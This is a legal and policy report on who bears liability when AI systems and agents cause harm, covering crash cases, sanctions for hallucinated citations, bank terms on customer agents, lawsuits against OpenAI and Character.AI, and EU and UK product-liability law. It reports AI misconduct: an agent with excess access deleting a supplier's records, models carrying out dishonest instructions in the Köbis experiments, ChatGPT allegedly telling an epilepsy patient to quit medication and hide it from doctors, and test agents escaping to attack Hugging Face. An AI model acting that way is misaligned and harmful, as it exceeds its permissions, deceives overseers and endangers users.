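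Agents make that condition harder to meet. A purchasing manager who has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten practitioners and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The practitioners said deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and its decisions, and some of their companies had created thousands of agents. About 80% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have an interest in the problem being large. Still, an automatic block on deleting a supplier's records would have done more in the linen case than another approval screen.

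### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, its operator can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and its makers. She named the idea after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

The usual example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake.

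The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to identify pedestrians away from a crossing. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning to Vasquez came about 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

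Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

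Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, so she could have done something. Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's relatives and stopped testing in Arizona. But only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted over the death, even though Uber had chosen the braking delay and had put her alone in a car that seldom required her to act, the same situation in which Skitka's students stopped noticing things.

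### Sharing the blame, or moving it

A civil jury can divide responsibility among several parties, which a criminal trial of one driver cannot do. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

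Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's cruise control. Lawyers for the victims replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

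0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but it could still change on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer, the *Washington Post* reported in 2025.

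Britain has decided in advance who is liable when a car drives itself. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains how two statutes move liability away from the person in the driving seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that person is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible instead. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The person in the seat must still take over if the car gives enough warning. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force, so this arrangement is untested.

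Interface wants courts to assign liability for AI agents in a similar way, based on five levels of autonomy. The user would keep most of the liability at the lowest levels, and more of it would pass to the developer at the highest, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Assigning responsibility for an agent is difficult because its user often chooses its level of autonomy. A car's owner cannot make it self-driving by neglecting to watch it, and British law protects the occupant only once the authorities have approved the vehicle. The hotel chain, by contrast, could switch off the approval screens to save time, and it would be odd if doing so reduced its responsibility for what the agent did next. Under a scheme for agents, responsibility would need to depend on how much autonomy the developer had designed the product for, as well as how much the user allowed it.

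### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have much more experience holding users to account in one narrow field, legal filings. Language models sometimes invent cases, with plausible names and quotations, and lawyers keep citing them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. The total includes cases involving people who represented themselves. Charlotin points out that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court, and that it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

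Penalties at the lower end are a few thousand dollars or less, often with compulsory training. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports that an Illinois bankruptcy court imposed a $5,500 penalty for citing four cases that did not exist.

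Lawyers who repeatedly cite fictitious cases fare worse. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases in one brief were fictitious. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge asked him to explain, he cited another fictitious case. She entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Law firms and newspapers tend to write about the dramatic cases, so these examples probably make the average penalty look heavier than it is.

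All four steps from harm to consequence are unusually easy when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist. The opposing lawyer has every reason to check the citations and tell the judge about a false one. A lawyer has to sign the filing, and in US federal courts the signature certifies that the signer made a reasonable inquiry first. The standard is clear, because a cited case either exists or it doesn't. The lawyer is already before the judge, who can impose a fine, remove the lawyer from the case or refer the lawyer for professional discipline.

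It also matters that the lawyer could easily have prevented the problem. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, whereas Vasquez had a fifth of a second after the warning. Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that checking is the only way to know whether a citation is real. Lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check. Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, though they published in 2025 and the tools have since changed.

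Even among the people using AI, responsibility is harder to assign when several of them share the work. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers who put text from ChatGPT into a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer told the court that he didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The Illinois court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000, which it could do without determining exactly whose job it was to check the cases.

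Courts are good at finding and punishing the person responsible, but there is no good evidence yet that the penalties make lawyers more careful. The database grew by more than a third in roughly four months, to about 1,600 cases in June 2026. That could mean that lawyers are ignoring the sanctions, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting the errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are in total, so the rate can't be calculated. Another court had already sanctioned the Illinois partner for the same thing, and lawyers at her firm had published articles warning about it.

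### What delegation does to blame and honesty

A lawyer cannot pass responsibility for a signed brief to someone else. But *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), a laboratory experiment with students in Zurich, showed that people who delegate other kinds of decision can sometimes shift responsibility for them.

In one experiment, participants played in groups of four. One person could divide 20 points equally, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second person and one each for the other two. He could also hand the decision to the second person, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair division. The other two could then pay to take points away from others in the group. When the first person delegated the decision and the second chose the unfair division, they mostly punished the second person and spared the first.

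People seem to have expected this. A little over half of those who chose first delegated when punishment was possible, compared with about one in six when it was not. Avoiding blame was evidently a large part of why they delegated.

The second person in that experiment was a human who could refuse and who lost points if punished. An AI agent has no points to lose, so an angry victim might punish the person who used it instead. The experiment can't show whether that would happen, but it suggests why a company might want an intermediary between itself and an unpopular decision.

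Delegating to a machine may also change what people ask for. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game in which participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie. Some made the reports themselves. Others had a machine do it and controlled the machine in one of three ways. About 600 people took part in the first study, where those in the machine groups had to delegate, and about 800 in the second, where delegation was voluntary. The results were roughly as follows:

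| How the participant made the report | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | 75% |
| Chose the data from which the machine would learn | 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

The less precisely people had to spell out the lie, the more of them cheated. Someone who sets a dial towards profit doesn't have to write "report a six whenever I roll a one", even though the machine will do something very similar. Most people instruct an agent by giving it a goal. A clerk who tells the purchasing agent to get linen as cheaply as possible, without asking how, is in much the same position as the person who sets the dial.

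In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for people and some for language models. They did not always request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions made the models comply less often but usually didn't stop them entirely. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings on how people give instructions don't depend on the model in the same way, but they come from a game with small stakes in which nobody investigated or punished cheating.

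These findings support holding users responsible for the goals they set as well as for their exact words. They don't show that a user should pay for every mistake an agent makes in pursuing an honest goal, as several American banks now want.

### When a bank's customer uses an agent

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks on the web for its user. The following month Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not let outside agents act inside its customers' accounts. He added that customers who used such agents should understand the risk because "there's a liability transfer", according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

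JPMorgan's new terms forbid customers to give an outside AI agent their login. If they do, the bank can treat the agent's actions as the customer's own instructions, even if the agent makes a mistake or does something the customer told it not to do. The change dates from 27 October 2026 according to More, while National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* gives 1 January 2027 for the updated agreement. Citigroup has adopted similar terms, which also cover cases where an AI tool leaks the customer's password. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk and, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, expects customers who withdraw an agent's permission to keep proof that they did.

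Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to move $5,000 into a better savings account, and the agent sends the money to the wrong place. Under these terms, the bank would not have to refund her. She would have to recover the money from whoever received it or from the company behind the agent.

The banks have a reasonable case. They didn't choose the agent, and one that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems and leaves no separate trail. US law also helps them. The federal rules on electronic payments, *12 C.F.R. PART 205—ELECTRONIC FUND TRANSFERS (REGULATION E)*, generally protect consumers against unauthorised transfers, but they don't cover transfers by someone to whom the customer gave access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting them. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls this part of the law "largely settled"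 and argues that the real risk lies in disputes between the user and the company that runs the agent.

The law limits what a bank can put in a contract, however. NAPSA's *Fraud in Banking System* (2025), a training presentation on financial fraud, notes that customers cannot waive their rights under the payments statute. Citigroup's clause on leaked passwords looks the most vulnerable to that rule, since the customer never gave the thief access. Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the use of agents to lead to litigation that tests these consumer protections.

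The banks also have money at stake. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Agents that moved customers' cash to wherever it earned most could force the banks to pay interest on these deposits, which at 3% would cost them about $47 billion a year. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* points out that Citigroup's customers face no extra liability for using the bank's own AI tools. Fear of fraud is probably genuine, but terms that scare customers away from rival agents also protect the banks' profits.

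The customer in this example resembles Elish's operator. She can choose whether to use the agent and what to ask of it, but she can't inspect its design or watch each step, and having to approve each step would defeat the purpose of using it. The company that built the agent has far more influence over how often it misdirects money, and the bank's terms leave her to pursue that company herself. Meta offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. If that applied to the misdirected transfer, she would still be $4,000 short.

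### When the user is accused of a crime

In the Florida State University lawsuits, the developer, OpenAI, says that responsibility rests with the user alone. A gunman killed two people and wounded several others on the university's campus in April 2025. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there and has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men killed, sued OpenAI in federal court. She also named Ikner as a defendant, so her claim against OpenAI doesn't depend on his being innocent.

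Her complaint alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the shooting. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports allegations that the chatbot helped him with operating weapons, told him when the campus would be busiest and encouraged his delusions. A survivor has sued separately, and by October OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss three lawsuits.

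OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged anything illegal and says the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could have found elsewhere on the internet. In court filings, it has argued that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026).

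The point about information makes a good deal of sense. A librarian who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest has done nothing wrong, and few people would want her to report every such question. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) takes this view, describing ChatGPT's answers as neutral and the questions as not obviously murderous.

The plaintiffs answer that the conversations have to be read together. They allege in the complaint, quoted in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), that the conversations "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that the user was planning to harm people. On this account, ChatGPT is like a librarian who has answered thousands of questions from the same visitor, about guns as well as opening hours, and remembers them all. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT composes its own replies instead of displaying what other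 people have written, and that OpenAI designed it to keep users talking. They argue that OpenAI should therefore have foreseen the danger and built in a way to alert someone. Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company.

Much will depend on what the messages said and on whether the law expects a company to read them as a whole. Such a duty would have drawbacks, since OpenAI would have to monitor private conversations and would sometimes report harmless people to the police. OpenAI already does some of this. It says its systems flag certain accounts and a human reviewer then considers whether to notify the authorities.

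Knowledge is easier to show in the lawsuits that seven families have brought against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities to the shooter's conversations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for this. OpenAI can hardly say that nobody had noticed anything, though it may still dispute that it had a legal duty to act.

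Other parties may still be liable for harm caused by a criminal. The Miami jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and still made Tesla pay, but McGee was only careless, and courts are generally slower to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime. OpenAI is asking the Florida court to end the cases before a jury can divide the blame in this way. It filed a further request in November, after the plaintiffs amended their claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026).

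## What an injured person must prove to win damages, and from whom

To win damages, an injured person must prove every element of her legal claim, so a company can win by defeating just one. OpenAI is attacking one element when it tells the Florida court that it had no duty to warn anyone. Which elements she must prove, and which companies she can sue, depend on the type of claim she brings.

The death of Bowen Wan can illustrate three of these routes. Wan, an Amazon engineer who had had epilepsy since she was 14, died in February 2026 at 31. Her parents are suing OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day schedule for coming off her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death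 in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. The allegations remain unproven.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Wan's parents would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being careless, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, that the carelessness caused her death, and that the law compensates the loss.

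Duty is probably the easiest element to prove when the injured person used the product, since companies generally owe a duty not to injure the people who use what they sell. It is harder for Vandana Joshi to prove in the Florida State case, because her husband was not using ChatGPT and was killed in someone else's crime.

To show breach, the Wans point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The Wans argue in their complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and it could answer that a firm rule against discussing medication would hurt people with sensible questions. The Wans could reply that a model can discuss medication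 without writing withdrawal schedules.

To prove foreseeability, the parents need to show only that OpenAI expected harm of this general kind, not this particular schedule. Critics' earlier complaints that the model, GPT-4o, was too agreeable help the parents' case. If no model had ever done anything similar, the claim would probably fail at this element or at breach, because a company is not careless for failing to guard against something it had no reason to expect. The parents could still argue that OpenAI tested too little, but they would have to show that reasonable tests would have revealed the problem.

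Causation has two parts here. Wan might have stopped her medication without ChatGPT, and she might have died even if she had kept taking it. Courts in cases about drugs and chemicals often approach the second question through statistics. If stopping a medicine multiplies the risk of sudden death by *k*, the share of deaths among people who stopped that would not otherwise have happened is roughly

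(*k* − 1) / *k*

If stopping made death five times as likely, the share would be 80%, which is enough for a court that asks what is more likely than not. If the risk rose by only half, the share would be 33% and the claim would fail, even if OpenAI had been very careless. (Both multiples are invented.)

A death clearly counts as a loss, but the linen supplier's loss might not, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A judge would first have to decide whether deleted invoices are damaged property.

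### Product liability

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The claimant must show that the thing was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered whether the advice in a book can be a product. Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it accepted that aeronautical charts could be. ChatGPT's schedule was advice in words, like the book, but a machine produced it for one patient from what she had typed, which makes it more like an instrument.

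American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bad weld on one bicycle. A design defect affects every copy of the product. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

California uses two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Both tests concern the product rather than how careful its designers were, so a claimant may satisfy either one even if nobody foresaw the model's behavior. A claim about missing warnings would be much weaker in that case, because California requires warnings only for risks that experts knew or could have known about at the time.

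A design claim can still fail, because one bad answer doesn't prove that the design is bad. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to one in ten million of the people who ask it about health, about 30 people a week would receive it. A jury might well decide that the help given to everyone else outweighed the danger to those 30.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage, however careful they were and even if the dynamite worked perfectly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, this kind of strict liability applies to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

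The Wans would quickly lose on this route, because an activity that hundreds of millions of people take part in each week is in common use. Testing how well AI agents can hack fits this route better. Few companies do it, and since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 they can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. But the first company to suffer such an escape could have called it unforeseeable. A court might also decide that stolen or deleted data is not physical harm.

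The table shows where each route is most likely to fail if nobody had seen the model's behaviour before.

| Route | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Likeliest point of failure | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Foreseeability, or breach | Any company or person in the chain who was careless |
| Product liability | No | Defect, especially if the complaint is about a missing warning | The product's maker, and often its sellers |
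| Abnormally dangerous activity | No | Showing that the activity was known to be highly dangerous | Whoever carried on the activity |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product concerns Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it shortly after he turned 14 and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed.

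Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This distinction is easy to apply to a complaint that an app doesn't check its users' ages. How it applies to the Wans is much less clear, because they complain about both what ChatGPT told their daughter and how OpenAI designed it.

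The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", MTSU reports, though she allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive it. The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train and adjust a model, and that Conway had ignored their rights. Even if FIRE is right, companies could still be liable for some output, because courts already award damages for some speech, such as defamation.

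The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Conway had decided only that the case could go forward, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. No jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

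### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the negligence claims can continue.

OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it, and an unhappy teenager confiding in a chatbot is not surprising. Adam's father says in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* that Adam had mentioned suicide roughly 250 to 270 times over seven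 months. If so, OpenAI will find it easier to contest causation than foreseeability.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, but each family must still prove its own case. The court has not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation.

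Causation can differ between victims, even when they died on the same day. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's case because it overlapped with hers. The judge refused, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

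On 14 October 2026 four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death, so these lawsuits avoid what may be the hardest element for the families to prove.

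### Section 230

For thirty years American internet companies have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says a website can't be treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a dangerous withdrawal schedule on a forum, an injured reader generally can't sue the forum. A company whose chatbot writes the schedule has a weaker defense, because the information doesn't obviously come from anyone else.

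There is little case law on this, but Bouck v. Meta comes close. Investors said they had lost money through fraudulent share advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images from the scammers' prompts. In March 2026 the court refused to apply Section 230, because the language would be "still the creation of Meta" even if scammers had inspired it. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Meta won a similar case that month in which the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithms had spread the advertisements. The Bouck investors also lost in the end, because federal securities law displaced their claims.

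Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* suggests that the statute might still protect an AI system that sorts or moderates users' posts without changing them. A summary of those posts would be harder to classify.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child who had used their platforms. The judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

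Section 230 now also offers less protection from the cost of a lawsuit. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, strongly criticise this ruling because they think the statute's main value was ending bad cases early. A longer case has an advantage for plaintiffs like Wan's parents, because a company that fails to get the case dismissed will usually have to hand over internal records.

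### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by defining them as products, and it would let people sue under federal law for harm these systems cause.

The bill would place most of the liability on developers, who would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. This seems sensible for a clinic that installs a chatbot without changing it. In the linen case, however, the hotel chain carelessly gave the agent too much access. Because the chain didn't modify the agent or deliberately misuse it, the supplier would have to sue the chain for ordinary negligence.

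### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already answered the question that Garcia left open. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (Law firms often give the date as 9 December, as the directive did before a correction in May.) A model released in September 2026 therefore stays under the old 1985 directive, unless a later update changes it so much that a court treats it as a new product.

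A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name, or makes it for their own use. Suppose a German company sells a health app built on an American developer's model, and the app gives a patient in Berlin the advice that Wan allegedly received. The German company is liable as the manufacturer of the app. The developer is also liable if its model, as a component, made the app defective. Because the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative. She can recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to get some of it back from the others. None of them can exclude its liability to her by contract. A company that substantially modifies the app and puts it back on the market also becomes a manufacturer, but a clinic that only uses it does not.

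She must prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that information, such as an e-book, is not a product, so the companies might argue that the app only supplied information, like the mushroom encyclopedia. That argument would probably fail, because she is complaining about the software, which gave unsafe advice.

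Under Article 9, if the injured person presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the defendant would otherwise hand over several million lines of logs.

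Under Article 10, the court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once an injured person proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its causal link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

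The general presumption should help most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact. It may make little difference in Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not. Finland and Sweden have gone further and dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

A claim about behaviour that nobody had seen before is most likely to fail because of the development-risk defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own staff missed the problem is not enough. The relevant knowledge includes what scientists learned while the company still controlled the product. If researchers found the fault in May and the company could have updated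 the model, it will struggle to use the defence for an injury in June.

Whether a developer can argue that a defect was undiscoverable depends largely on how broadly the court describes the defect. Language models are widely known to give bad medical advice sometimes, so a developer could hardly ever claim that this was undiscoverable. It could more plausibly make that claim about a tendency to tell patients with epilepsy to hide things from their doctors. Eversheds Sutherland describe the test as specific to the product and defect in question, which favours the developer. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it, but it is unclear whether any will do so for AI.

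### Who falls outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The linen supplier would get nothing, because it is a company and its invoices were business records. Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for his flights because of Air Canada's chatbot, would also get nothing, since his loss was purely financial. Both would have to rely on contract or negligence.

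About two months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, by Eversheds Sutherland's count. Another 12 EU member states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so until France passes its law, a French patient can't rely on the new presumptions directly against a developer. French judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

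### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The linen supplier could have used these rules if its case had involved a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

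On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

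The AI Act allows regulators to fine a company but doesn't compensate the people it has harmed, which is the weakness in Kokalari's argument. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive doesn't fully cover these stages, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and their victim was a company, so the directive would probably not have covered the attack even if it had been in force.

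The split does not entirely follow party lines. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, is among those who see gaps in the law.

### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy has adopted much of what the Commission abandoned. Its Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, makes fault easier for claimants to prove but doesn't create strict liability, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of an AI system's logs, its risk-management documents and information about human oversight. If the other party refuses without justification, the court can treat the claimant's version of the facts as admitted. If a company broke a duty under the AI Act and the claimant suffered harm, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the company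 proves otherwise. Claimants can also sue the company's liability insurer directly.

In Italy, the linen supplier could use the decree to get the hotel chain's logs. It would find it harder to get evidence from a model developer that was not a defendant, because a third party that refuses to disclose faces a penalty of between €1,500 and €10,000. A developer might rather pay that than show its test results to someone who could sue it next. The presumption of causation will also be of limited use for now, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

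British law is still based on the old European directive, which Parliament put into the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is unclear whether that Act covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed changes in October 2026. *Product liability* proposes that software and AI systems count as products however they are supplied, that victims can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and that courts can presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new statute is some way off. Northern Ireland, however, must under its post-Brexit arrangements adopt the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states.

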